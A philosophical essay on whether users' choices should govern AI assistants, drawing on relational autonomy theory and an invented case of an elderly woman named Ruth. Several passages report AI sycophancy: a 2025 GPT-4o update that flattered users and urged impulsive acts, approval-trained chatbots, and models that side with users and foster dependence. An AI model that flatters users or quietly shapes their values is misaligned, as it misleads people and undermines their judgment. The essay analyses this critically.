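# Relational autonomy, care ethics and user sovereignty over AI assistants

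## What user sovereignty claims, and the users who test it

User sovereignty is the view that users' choices, within the limits of the law and others' rights, determine what an AI assistant should do for them and which values it should serve. An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that converses in ordinary language and can increasingly act for its user, for example by sending a letter or paying a bill. On this view, the assistant is roughly like a secretary whose employer makes the decisions, even though the secretary may know more about many things.

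The view owes much of its appeal to the value of autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that do not come from manipulation or other distorting forces. Feminist philosophers have often distrusted this ideal because it seemed to treat the self-sufficient individual as the model of a person. Some revised it by developing theories of relational autonomy, which hold that self-government depends on, or partly consists in, social relationships and conditions. The ethics of care, a related tradition, starts from people's need for one another's help. Both raise the same problem for user sovereignty, which is that an assistant could carry out every choice a person makes and leave that person less able, over time, to run their own life. Defenders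 of user sovereignty reply that an assistant that overrides people's choices because of such worries is practising paternalism, meaning interference for a person's own good, and that adults have a right to be free of it.

### From the consumer to the user

The view has a forerunner in economics. The English economist William Harold Hutt popularised the phrase "consumers' sovereignty" and may have coined it. In *Economists and the Public* (1936), he called consumers sovereign when, as citizens, they keep the power to demand or refuse goods and have not handed it to political institutions "for authoritarian use". Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, reads the phrase as a recasting of John Stuart Mill's idea, in *On Liberty* (1859), of the individual's sovereignty over himself. The phrase also drew on a comparison between shopping and voting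 that other economists had already made. The American Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that the market is a democracy in which every penny gives a right to vote.

Hutt did not claim that consumers know what is good for them. He thought that other people mould our tastes, sometimes on purpose, and he doubted the social usefulness of persuasive advertising. He also found the taste of his own day appalling, but thought a liberal had to tolerate it. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, writes that Hutt was concerned with who should hold power in a free society and paid only passing attention to consumers' welfare. Hutt's contemporary Frederic Benham, who taught at the London School of Economics, was even more relaxed about influence. Benham wrote that even a king whose slaves advise and cajole him "remains a monarch none the less".

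Consumer sovereignty applies imperfectly to assistants. Hutt's consumer exercises power by leaving one seller for another, and Hutt wanted a strong state to keep the sellers competing. Someone who has spent a year telling one assistant about their marriage and medicines may find it harder to leave. Consumers also use their power to determine what producers make, whereas users direct what an assistant does in their own lives, sometimes in place of a friend or relative.

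### The argument and its strengths

Set out in steps, the case for user sovereignty runs as follows.

1. People are normally the best judges of their own lives.
2. Respecting people's autonomy means carrying out their informed choices.
3. An assistant that does so needs no further warrant for the values it serves.

Premise 1 is a generalisation about knowledge. Mill defended it by arguing that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can, and cares more about how things turn out. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, and Mill applied his doctrine only to people with mature faculties.

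Premise 2 is a moral claim, and one can accept it without accepting premise 1, as Hutt's position shows. The philosopher Joel Feinberg counted a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over themselves among the meanings of autonomy, and a person can have the right to decide something while deciding it badly. The word "informed" matters because acting on an order that rests on a plain mistake of fact doesn't show respect for Ruth or anyone else.

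Premise 3 applies the argument to machines. An assistant has to serve some values, since even choosing whether to add a warning expresses one. If the user supplies those values, the provider (the company that trains and runs the assistant) has nothing further to justify.

The argument for user sovereignty is strongest as a protection against the provider. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that a company that trained its models to obey or refuse according to its own view of the social good would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". On the user-sovereignty view, someone who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without a sermon. Unlike a moralising shopkeeper, who annoys only the customers of one shop, a moralising provider reaches everyone who uses its assistant, in private and without having been elected by any of them.

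The older worry is about officials. Hutt was troubled by Nazi sympathies among voters and politicians in South Africa, where he was writing, and he feared that socialist planning would end in dictatorship. A program with access to people's letters and their views on religion would tempt any government that wished to steer them. Under user sovereignty, such a government at least could not excuse steering people by claiming to act for their benefit.

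People who claim expertise in judging others' autonomy can also be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that theorists and institutions have judged children, people with some cognitive disabilities and members of oppressed groups to lack autonomy because they failed one criterion or another. The inclusion of oppressed groups is a reason to be wary of tests for who may decide. Hutt himself applied his principle selectively. He opposed apartheid in print but proposed weighting votes by income or taxes to reduce the effect of enfranchising black South Africans. For reasons like these, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must cover most adults, because that status protects them from unchecked paternalism. An assistant is in a poor position to make exceptions because it has little information beyond the conversation.

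These strengths are serious reasons not to refuse, overrule or secretly steer people, but they do not show that an assistant must keep quiet. Mill thought that others may reason with a person, warn them and plead with them, even uninvited, so long as the person keeps the final decision.

### Approval and choice

Much of an assistant's conduct comes from its training, which relies partly on other people's ratings. This complicates premise 3, which describes that conduct as following from the user's choices. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the model is adjusted to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that the scores commonly come from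 a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to estimate what a person would prefer. Some developers add signals from ordinary users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly to attract heart emojis, which users attach to about one reply in a thousand. This kind of training rewards whatever pleases people at the moment they react. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly, because people tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends.

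The goodbyes show that ratings can teach an assistant to end conversations rather than prolong them. This assistant also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. But momentary approval can mislead in worse ways. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the update because the users who tried it liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days.

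*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports another case in which people liked answers that did not serve them well. Participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model, one that tended to take their side, rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. This may be partly because the sycophantic model less often mentioned the other person or considered that person's point of view.

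A defender of user sovereignty can reply that a tap on a heart is not an informed choice, and that premise 2 does not state that it is. On this view, the ratings are a bad proxy and the remedy is a better one. That seems right, but someone then has to say which of a person's many expressions of wanting count as choices. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. An assistant that maximises expressed wants will reinforce impulses that its user would later reject, and one that tries to infer the user's "true" values without some principled constraint may read arbitrary values into what the user does.

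### Ruth

Consider an invented case. Ruth is 79 and widowed. She has mild memory loss, and she talks to her assistant for three hours a day. Her daughter Anna visits on Sundays. Ruth makes three requests of the assistant:

- Tell Anna to stop coming.
- Pay my bills and answer my letters without asking me.
- Stop suggesting that I ring people.

Dependency, vulnerability and isolation are different conditions, though people who worry about users like Ruth tend to use the words almost interchangeably. Dependent people need another's help to meet basic needs or run their lives, whether temporarily or permanently. Vulnerable people are exposed to harm, especially harm they cannot easily foresee or fend off. Isolated people have too few other people in their lives. A paralysed man with a good team of carers and a full house depends heavily on others but is not isolated. A healthy programmer who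 has moved to a strange city may go weeks without a real conversation and need nobody's help. A rich, sociable widower with a new admirer online may be neither dependent nor isolated, yet very vulnerable to fraud. Ruth spends a lot of time with an assistant, three hours a day, but we cannot tell from that whom else she sees.

"Best judge" in premise 1 is a comparative standard, so the fewer people who know Ruth well, the more easily she meets it. But people find out what they think partly through others who contradict them or remember things differently, so isolation could make her a worse judge than she was, even if she remains the best one available. Memory loss makes this decline more likely.

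Dependency challenges premise 2 because carrying out a person's choice can change what they are able to choose later. If Ruth has an assistant handle her letters for a year, she may no longer be able to handle them herself.

Vulnerability bears on both premises through influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that the more strongly an assistant adheres to its model of a user's values, the more the user is likely to trust it, and the more it is then likely to shape those values. Meanwhile, an assistant with a long memory of past conversations keeps updating its model of the user. Ruth spends three hours a day with one adviser, whereas Benham's cajoled monarch had many courtiers, who presumably disagreed with one another. Still, the experiments on sycophancy found effects across a broad population, which is a reason not to treat old or lonely people as a separate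 class. If this kind of influence defeats premise 1 for Ruth, it also threatens that premise for many 35-year-olds.

None of this shows that Ruth lacks autonomy. Philosophers distinguish the autonomy of a person as a whole from autonomy with respect to a particular trait or activity. The standard example is an addicted smoker who governs most of life well but cannot govern the smoking. Mild memory loss might matter to the bills and hardly at all to whether Ruth enjoys hearing the same suggestion every afternoon, so her requests need separate answers.

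Ruth is entitled to refuse visitors in her own home, and Anna has no right to come. Under user sovereignty, the assistant should send the message, perhaps after making sure that Ruth means it. But we don't know why she asks. She may have wanted quiet Sundays for years, or she may have quarrelled with Anna last week and told the assistant only her side.

Ruth's request about bills and letters is a single choice that settles many later ones. Even under user sovereignty, a good match between the assistant and her values would not be enough here. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people seeking advice favoured an AI advisor that reasoned from their preferred values, even when its recommendation did not follow from those values. When the researchers asked about using the same advisors for tasks that gave the AI more autonomy, that preference weakened and more participants opted out. Participants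 were not always willing to use even an advisor that matched them in both reasons and decisions. Ruth has given explicit permission, but it is hard to say how long that permission lasts. She can revoke it only if she knows what the assistant is doing, and "without asking me" removes the most obvious way of finding out. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that when a person's values change over time, rational choice should give weight to past and future values as well as present ones. In two years, Ruth will be living under this arrangement and may not remember having made it.

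The case for user sovereignty looks strongest for Ruth's request that the assistant stop urging her to phone people. The request doesn't affect anyone's money, and she can reverse it with a sentence. A friend might keep urging her after she said "stop", and Mill would have allowed it, but the friend would at least be risking the friendship, while an assistant risks nothing comparable. However, a system trained on approval would also tend to drop the subject, whatever Ruth's reasons were. She may have thought about her acquaintances and decided she has had enough of them, or she may find the calls hard to begin and be glad of anything that lets her put them off.

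## When a choice is one's own: reflection, deference and adapted preferences

Ruth's words alone don't settle whether a request is her own choice, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what would. Feminists have done much of the work on the hardest cases, in which a person is treated badly but seems content with the arrangement.

### The self-made man and his critics

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminists who distrusted autonomy objected to an "atomistic" picture of the person as separate from the relationships in which people live, and to the related ideal of the self-made man. Alison Jaggar and Lorraine Code questioned whether self-sufficiency was worth promoting. The ideal also put women at a political disadvantage, because if autonomous people must renounce close ties, and society expects women to value those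 ties, women lose the standing that comes with being called autonomous.

From the late 1980s a number of feminists set out to recover the concept of autonomy, partly because it is hard to explain what oppression does to people's choices without some idea of what an undamaged choice would be. Jennifer Nedelsky argued in 1989 that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones, not isolation, enable people to be autonomous. In 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar published *Relational Autonomy*, a collection whose introduction sorted the earlier complaints about the concept into five kinds and mapped the theories that might answer them.

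In its mildest sense, relational autonomy means only that a person can be autonomous without being self-sufficient. Someone can rely on a husband, a sister and a home help and still run her own life. Most relational theorists go further and study how upbringing, class, race and treatment by others strengthen or weaken the ability to choose. Several of them still hold a procedural account, on which a choice is autonomous, whatever its content, if the person reflected on it in the right way or could do so. This suits feminists who don't want to tell other women how to live, since a wish to look after one's parents can be as autonomous as a wish to live alone. It also means that people can govern themselves badly and still be autonomous.

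### A wife, a fox and Vasanti

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, from a 1973 essay, has become a standard test for these theories. She dresses to please her husband, entertains the people he likes and gladly moves to another city for his job. He does not give way on other matters in return. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy, and proud of how she serves him. Hill (1991), in *Servility and self-respect*, finds something morally defective in such a person, yet worries that nobody has a right to complain if she sacrifices only her own interests. He argues that she fails to respect herself as a moral equal.

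Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, points out that the case of Hill's wife is only puzzling if nobody threatens her and she has other decent options. She would defer even then, but many women in unequal relationships, probably most, are choosing the best of a bad set of options. The obstacle for them is their circumstances, not their values.

The other two cases concern adaptive preferences, meaning preferences shaped by the lack of better options. Jon Elster's example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster held that this change happens unconsciously, to spare the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. That makes it different from learning, as when someone tastes the grapes and finds them sour.

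Martha Nussbaum describes poor working women in India who chose to stay with husbands who beat them. One of them, Vasanti, thought the violence was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, something that came with leaving her own family and depending on a man. She had stopped expecting a marriage without beatings but, unlike the fox, had not persuaded herself that what she lacked was worthless.

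### Standing behind a wish

Harry Frankfurt's theory starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A man may want a drink and also wish that he didn't. For Frankfurt, a desire is autonomous when the person identifies with it wholeheartedly at this higher level. The Deferential Wife easily meets this condition. Andrea Westlund, whose own theory grew partly out of this case, remarks on how unambivalent she seems. The fox probably meets it too, since he may be content not to want the grapes.

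Vasanti's case is less clear because "identify" can mean either acknowledging a desire as part of oneself or approving of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Vasanti may acknowledge her readiness to stay without approving of it. If acknowledgement is enough, an addict who admits to the addiction counts as autonomous in acting on it. If approval is necessary, the theory excludes much that is plainly ours, since few people approve of everything about themselves.

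The best-known objection involves a hypnotist who implants both a desire and a wholehearted approval of it. The victim passes Frankfurt's test, because the test concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together at one moment. A related worry is that oppression or manipulation can taint the approval just as it taints the desire. Asking whether the person approves of that approval only raises the same question one level up, and so on without end.

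Defenders of such theories can reply that the alternatives are worse. Garnett argues that human psychology is so plastic that almost any attitude, including deference, can belong to someone's deepest self. The Deferential Wife may have acquired her values through the same kind of upbringing as other people. A theory that excluded those values from her deepest self would have to posit a true self quite separate from her actual psychology.

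Marilyn Friedman's version requires reflective endorsement, though the reflection can be emotional or even unconscious. If a woman stays with an abusive husband because of religious or moral convictions about marriage, and those convictions are what she really cares about, Friedman counts her decision as autonomous. This holds even if she foresees that staying will reduce her autonomy later, because people can value other things besides autonomy. Friedman accepts that coercion makes people's reflections a less reliable guide to what they care about, but she thinks they can still get it right. Vasanti's decision to stay would therefore count as autonomous if she made it because of such a conviction, but not if she had merely given up thinking about it.

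Friedman softens this by setting a threshold. The Deferential Wife can reach it if deference expresses her deepest commitments, but she remains less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Friedman keeps the threshold low because she believes traditional women's lives often express values worth caring about, even in conditions that people ought to resist. Diana Meyers, in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), objects that grading people above the threshold brings back the judgement about content that Friedman meant to avoid. This objection seems right, because if two women have reflected equally well, a procedural account gives no obvious reason to rank the one who rejects such norms as more autonomous.

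### Where the wish came from

John Christman handles the case of the hypnotist by considering how a desire came about. In the later version of his test, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on its origins. Being alienated from a desire means judging it negatively or reacting against it emotionally. A victim of hypnosis who learned the truth would presumably feel alienated. The fox might too, if he realised that he gave up grapes only because the vine was too high, but he might also not mind. Plenty of people know that they took up their career after failing to get into another one, and are glad they did. If the fox has the same attitude, it is hard to see why his preference should fail the test.

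The Deferential Wife may also pass Christman's test because her upbringing shaped her too thoroughly for her to object to it, which is more troubling. Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student, successful and well liked, who spends a lot of time and money trying to have the right look. She has so fully absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she had watched it take hold. The same could be true of a woman whose parents raised her to serve a husband. Christman tolerates this result for a political reason. He wants the vast majority of adults to count as citizens whose consent can make a government legitimate, and a test strict enough to exclude the student would also exclude many voters.

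Meyers treats autonomy as a competency, a set of skills for finding out what one wants, defining oneself and directing one's life. In Veltman and Piper's volume she lists skills of introspection, communication, memory, imagination, reasoning, self-nurture and volition. She includes communication because people need others' perceptions, knowledge and advice. Volition includes the ability to keep to one's goals under pressure from others to conform.

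A person can have these skills but little chance to use them on the largest questions. Meyers distinguishes local autonomy, the ability to decide in particular situations, from programmatic autonomy, the ability to decide matters such as whether to marry or have children. A girl brought up to marry may become a shrewd judge of everyday matters without ever seriously considering whether to marry. Vasanti may likewise have been able to run a household but not to picture herself outside it. The Deferential Wife seems worse off on this account, since she barely practises the skill of defining herself.

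Meyers does not rule out any choice as non-autonomous because of its content. She writes that outsiders cannot conclude that women who comply even with female genital cutting never do so autonomously. She recommends education that strengthens autonomy skills and leaves the conclusion open. One programme invited women to imagine the lives of others who shared their religion but not their culture. Meyers expects people with well-practised skills to submit to oppressive practices less often, but she doesn't guarantee it. She also thinks the skills weaken without use. An assistant that did Ruth's remembering and weighing for her could therefore affect her autonomy without influencing any of her opinions.

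### Answering for oneself

Westlund's theory starts instead from the observation that a person can reflect at length and still be in the grip of someone else's outlook. To be autonomous, she must be disposed to hold herself answerable to critical perspectives other than her own. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place, only one of whom is prepared to take up objections and respond to them. In Westlund's view, only that woman is autonomous, even if nobody ever convinces her. A person can answer with a story instead of debating, and the critic can be imaginary.

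Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, holds that the Deferential Wife is autonomous, however subordinate, if she would answer for her deference herself, but not if she hears every challenge as really addressed, through her, to her husband. Vasanti seems to meet this test, since she had an explanation for why she put up with her marriage and might well have discussed it. For the fox, we would need to know whether he would reconsider if somebody bent the branch down. Westlund says that answerability requires some humility, because one must be open to finding that one cannot defend what one values. Too much confidence can therefore undermine autonomy, just as too little can.

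Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, argues that this account is not neutral about values, because holding oneself answerable already means applying a norm to oneself. Stoljar, commenting alongside Benson, asks about people whom nobody ever challenges, since the disposition to answer develops through education and open debate. Westlund accepts that a person can be answerable but unchallenged, and still counts such a person as self-governing. She suggests that most of us hold some deep values that no one has ever questioned.

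Benson's own account of autonomy requires a sense of self-worth. People must regard themselves as competent and worthy to answer for what they do. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her temperament as hysteria. She loses faith in herself for reasons that a respected profession supports. Her reasoning is intact, but she no longer thinks she is fit to speak for herself. Carolyn McLeod similarly argues that autonomy requires self-trust, using the case of a woman who grieves after an early miscarriage. People often tell women in this position that the loss was a blessing in disguise, which can leave them doubting their own feelings.

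Philosophers call theories like Benson's weakly substantive, because they require a certain attitude to oneself but do not prescribe what to choose. The Deferential Wife seems not to meet this requirement, given how little she thinks her interests matter. Yet she is proud of playing her role well, and Westlund notes that in one ordinary sense her self-worth depends on her deference. Benson's student may meet the requirement outright, if she considers herself well able to answer for her conduct by the standards of the fashion industry. Benson is willing to count some such people as autonomous because he doesn't want to reserve autonomy for those with a liberal, egalitarian view of their own worth. Others conclude that autonomy depends on more than a person's psychology, and that a theory must also take account of her circumstances or the norms she lives by.

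Garnett offers a way to keep both reactions to the Deferential Wife. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat another's wanting something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. Taking a doctor's advice is different, because the patient relies on the doctor's judgement, not the doctor's wishes. Love is different too, because it aims at the other person's interests. A parent may let a toddler wear her red shoes because having some control over what she wears is good for her, without treating her wishes as orders. On this view, the wife may autonomously choose to defer, and in doing so choose to live under someone else's rule.

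A perfectly user-sovereign assistant would fit Garnett's definition almost word for word. That isn't necessarily an objection to such an assistant. But if he is right, carrying out Ruth's wishes is different from caring for her, even though the two often lead to the same act.

### Ruth's message to Anna

If Ruth has wanted quiet Sundays since long before she had an assistant, her request passes almost any of these tests, even if it is selfish or unwise.

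If a quarrel prompted the message and she is half hoping for a protest, she is not wholehearted, and Friedman would doubt that it expresses what she most cares about.

Ruth may instead long to see more of Anna. Because Anna always arrives late and leaves within the hour, Ruth may have come to feel, like the fox, that she never much liked visitors. She could be wholehearted about this and still be dismayed to realise how the feeling arose.

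Finally, she may believe that she is a burden and that Anna would rather be elsewhere. If she is weighing what is good for Anna, her choice is ordinary generosity, but if she thinks her own wishes don't count, Benson would question whether she is speaking for herself.

Ruth's memory loss complicates each of these stories. Meyers counts memory among the skills of autonomy, and Ruth may remember the quarrel but not the month of kind visits before it. The scale of the decision also matters, since putting Anna off this weekend calls for local autonomy, while ending the visits for good would shape the rest of Ruth's life.

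Ruth says the same sentence in every version. On all the procedural accounts, wanting to refuse a daughter's visits is not suspect in itself, but the fact that Ruth asked for it doesn't show that the choice is her own. That depends on how she reflected, how the wish arose or whether she would answer for it, which we can't tell from the sentence alone.

A defender of user sovereignty can turn to a thinner theory. Uma Narayan proposes that we count a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult, has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment, and is not under outright coercion. Ruth's memory loss is mild, so her request would very likely qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that such a conception may suit questions about paternalism and state power, and it is a sensible basis for presuming that Ruth may have her way. But this presumption is a guide to how others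 should treat her when they don't know her reasons. It doesn't show that the choice is hers in the fuller sense, and it isn't a reason to avoid finding out.

A person who fails one of the fuller tests still has a claim to respect. James Rocha, another of Benson's fellow commentators, suggests that we owe respect to anyone capable of autonomy, whether or not they have achieved it. On his view, others may try to persuade such a person but not coerce her.

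The tests also differ in how easily an outsider can apply them. Meyers admits that most of them, including her own, look "fanciful if not downright comical" for a social worker who must decide quickly. She thinks Westlund's may be the best available for that purpose, because a social worker can ask people for their reasons and listen to the reply. The same applies to an assistant. Asking Ruth "What would Anna say about this?" gives her something to answer, while "Are you sure?" mostly reveals whether she is wavering. However, an assistant that asks such questions is also taking part in her reflection.

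### Reflecting with the assistant

Suppose Ruth does talk it over, and after an hour says that she has thought carefully and stands by her request. If she talked it over with the assistant, and talks to hardly anyone else, how much can we learn from her endorsement? The philosophers who devised these tests did not consider AI assistants, so most of the argument here extends their theories.

Christman came closest, in the same symposium as Benson. He wrote that if the point of answerability is to make sure people have thought their commitments through, then answering to a machine would do, provided it "were cleverly programmed to ask the right questions of us". He meant this as a difficulty for Westlund, since her condition would then require no particular relationship between people. Westlund replied that answerability is more than skill in sifting reasons, because the autonomous person feels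 that she owes others a response. Ruth probably doesn't owe the assistant a response, though she may owe Anna one. But since Westlund allows imaginary critics, an assistant could still help by presenting Anna's side.

So reflecting with a machine does not disqualify Ruth's endorsement, but it may not meet Christman's proviso about the right questions. In the sycophancy experiments, the model that took people's side was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel. An assistant like that would help Ruth find reasons for her request, but it would leave Anna out.

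For Frankfurt and Friedman, Ruth's endorsement of a choice is part of what makes it her own. Separately, Anna, or anyone else who wonders whether Ruth means it, can treat the endorsement as evidence that she does. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more readily Ruth would endorse a settled wish than a passing one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth's wish is as likely to be settled as passing. After an hour with a blunt friend, nine in ten of her settled wishes survive, but only three in ten of her passing ones. If this wish survives, the chance that it is settled rises from 50% to 75%. With an agreeable assistant, nine in ten settled wishes and eight in ten passing ones survive, so the chance rises only to 53%, even though Ruth sounds just as convinced as she does after talking to her friend.

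Whether the choice is actually hers depends on the theory. On Frankfurt's theory, her wholeheartedness counts however she came by it, so the manipulation problem arises again, though the assistant's influence is gentler than a hypnotist's. On Christman's, it depends on whether she would feel alienated from the wish if she saw how it grew over those evenings. There may be a definite answer to that, but she is unlikely to get it by asking the assistant.

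Deference can also become circular. Garnett observes that two people cannot defer entirely to each other, because each would be waiting for the other to want something. Ruth and her assistant could fall into a looser version of this. Suppose she asks what to do about Anna, and the assistant, drawing on its model of her values, repeats the complaint she made on Tuesday. She takes it as advice. They don't get stuck as Garnett's couple would, but they end up treating a remark she made in a temper as a settled policy, which neither of them has examined.

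People have always reflected with biased companions. Ruth's husband may have been her main confidant for fifty years, with strong opinions about Anna, and nobody would say that her choices in those years were not her own. This is a good reason to reject any view on which having one main confidant, or a machine as a confidant, is enough to discredit a choice. A husband who agreed with everything would have been no better a check than a sycophantic assistant, and one like the doctor in Benson's example would have been worse. An assistant that reliably brought up Anna's side might be better than either. What matters is whether the confidant would have responded differently if the wish had poorly reflected what Ruth cares about.

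There is evidence besides her endorsement. She may have told a neighbour two years ago that she wanted quiet Sundays. She may say the same on mornings when she hasn't discussed it, or keep to it after hearing Anna out. None of these depends on last night's conversation, and together they could justify considerable confidence that the choice is hers.

The same doubt would apply if the assistant talked Ruth out of sending the message. Her change of heart would be no better evidence than her original resolve. A provider that trained its assistant to favour family visits could not cite users' later gratitude as proof that it had only helped them discover what they wanted.

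## When circumstances are part of autonomy: Oshana, Stoljar and Mackenzie

Suppose Ruth passes all these tests. She has wanted quiet Sundays for years, told a neighbour so long ago, and would defend the wish to anyone who asked. Some philosophers would still ask whether a bus stops near her house, who else visits, and what she could do if she changed her mind. They hold socially constitutive accounts, on which certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is and not only causes of it. If they are right, two people can want the same thing for the same reasons, after equally good reflection, yet one can be less autonomous than the other.

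### Causes and constituents

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that other people affect a person's autonomy, but they disagree about how. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, explains that on causal accounts, parents, friends and institutions help a person develop and keep certain capacities, but autonomy consists only in having and using those capacities. On a constitutive account, the definition of autonomy includes a person's social position, so even a complete description of her mind would leave out part of what makes her autonomous.

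Causal theorists think autonomy resembles fitness, which is a condition of the body even though exercise and sleep help to produce it. Constitutive theorists think autonomy is at least partly like employment, which isn't a condition of anyone's body or mind, since nobody can be an employee without an employer.

Kauppinen, in *The Social Dimension of Autonomy*, argues that social conditions both help cause autonomy and partly constitute it. The causes include upbringing, through which people acquire the capacity to choose, and recognition from others, which they need to have the confidence to use it. But Kauppinen also thinks that autonomy partly consists in a social standing, free of domination and exclusion, that gives a person access to worthwhile activities. He adds this because recognition works through what people experience, and they don't always notice that someone dominates them.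 For example, a husband might secretly arrange for the only bank in town to refuse his wife a loan. He would then control part of her life even before she applied, though her confidence would be intact.

### Oshana and the two housewives

Marina Oshana's theory is the fullest constitutive account. She holds that people are autonomous when they have de facto power and authority over the choices and actions that matter to the direction of their lives. "De facto" means that a legal or moral right to decide is not enough. In her chapter in Veltman and Piper's volume, she divides this into three parts: the ability to oversee the decisions, activities and relationships that are central to human agency; the warrant to do so; and the power to act on that ability.

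Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, recounts Oshana's example of two women who come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological processes. One lives in a society that offers her no way out of the role. A purely psychological theory implies that they are equally autonomous, whereas Oshana's allows that the woman with a way out is more autonomous.

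Some of Oshana's conditions are internal. As Baumann sets them out, a person must be self-aware and able to reason, must acknowledge the main features of her own identity (even those she dislikes), and must regard herself as worthy of directing her life. The external conditions set Oshana apart:

- **Regulative control.** She can manage the key parts of her life against people or institutions that might try to coerce her.
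- **Adequate options.** She has a range of real alternatives, including at least one that does not amount to giving up her autonomy.
- **Substantive independence.** She has enough material and psychological resources, can pursue goals that differ from those of people with influence over her without fear of serious reprisal, and need not answer for other people's needs beyond what her role reasonably demands.

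These conditions restrict a person's situation, not what she may want. On Oshana's view, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be. A newly released prisoner who would rather return to prison is still autonomous if he can reason competently, because he is not under guard, even though he wants to be. Baumann compares two people with the same competitive streak. Hanna is happy with hers but lives among people who would not let her drop it or leave. Peter hates his but has plenty of options and nobody to stop him. Judged by their attitudes, Hanna is autonomous about her competitiveness and Peter isn't, but Oshana's external conditions can reverse that judgment.

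Everyone depends on others for something, so Oshana needs a way to tell ordinary dependence from the kind that removes control. She proposes asking whether important areas of the person's life are at risk, how much effort it would take to challenge the threat, and what the person would have to give up to do so. Her example is low-paid work. A hotel maid who is one pay cheque from losing her home may like her job, but if she can't afford to refuse her employer's demands, the employer has power over much more of her life than her work.

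The maid's case supports Oshana better than her example of Shakila, an eight-year-old Afghan girl whom another family held captive as compensation for her uncle's offence. Oshana suspects that even defenders of thin conceptions would deny that Shakila was autonomous. She is no doubt right, but Narayan's thin conception already excludes children and people under outright coercion, and Shakila was both. The maid is an adult and nobody is forcing her, so she falls short of autonomy only on a theory like Oshana's.

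Critics think Oshana's theory requires too much for autonomy. Christman objects that people under crushing oppression still make plans and hold commitments that are plainly their own, and Meyers points to rebels who flourish by defying the norms around them. Khader asks what we gain by calling opportunities "autonomy" when we already have the word "opportunity". Oshana can answer that she means something narrower, since someone who can choose among forty kinds of tea but has no say over where she lives has many opportunities but little control. It is harder for her to answer Meyers's example of the rebels, whose lives seem self-directed in one way but not in another.

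Baumann suggests that the two sides use the concept of autonomy for different purposes. Christman needs it to settle whose consent counts in politics, so oppressed people must be able to pass his test. Oshana needs it to judge whether institutions leave people in charge of their lives, and a test that an enslaved man could pass would be no use for that. This seems right, and Ruth's case raises both questions separately: whether an assistant should take her instructions seriously, and how much of her life she actually controls.

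### Stoljar's two views

In a 2000 essay, Natalie Stoljar defended what she called the feminist intuition, that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. On this view, whether a preference is autonomous depends partly on its content. If a woman wants to serve her husband because she has absorbed the idea that women exist to serve, her preference is not autonomous, however carefully she has reflected on it.

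The usual objection to theories that restrict the content of preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is that they confuse ruling oneself with ruling oneself rightly. Benson also pointed out, and Stoljar has since conceded, that her essay conflated a limit on what an autonomous person may want with a requirement that the person be able to recognise what is wrong with a norm. These are different conditions, because someone may recognise what is wrong with a norm and follow it anyway.

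Stoljar's 2014 chapter in Veltman and Piper's volume locates the problem in a person's options rather than in her preferences. She finds two models of adaptive preferences in Elster's work. On the psychological model, the fault lies in the unconscious process that forms the preference, as when the fox stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. Donald Bruckner's counterexample is a widow who, after a period of mourning, gradually stops wanting a future with her dead husband and starts wanting one with somebody new. She didn't decide to change her preference either, but it would be odd to deny that the new one is her own.

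The other model concerns freedom to do otherwise. On this model, the problem is that the person lacks options she would choose in better conditions. Khader takes it to require the right social conditions, in which people can go against oppressive norms without being worse off for it. Stoljar also uses the model to answer philosophers who defend women like Vasanti as sensible bargainers making the best of bad options. She argues that such bargaining is evidence of rational competence, but that even a good bargain may not be autonomous if the conditions are bad.

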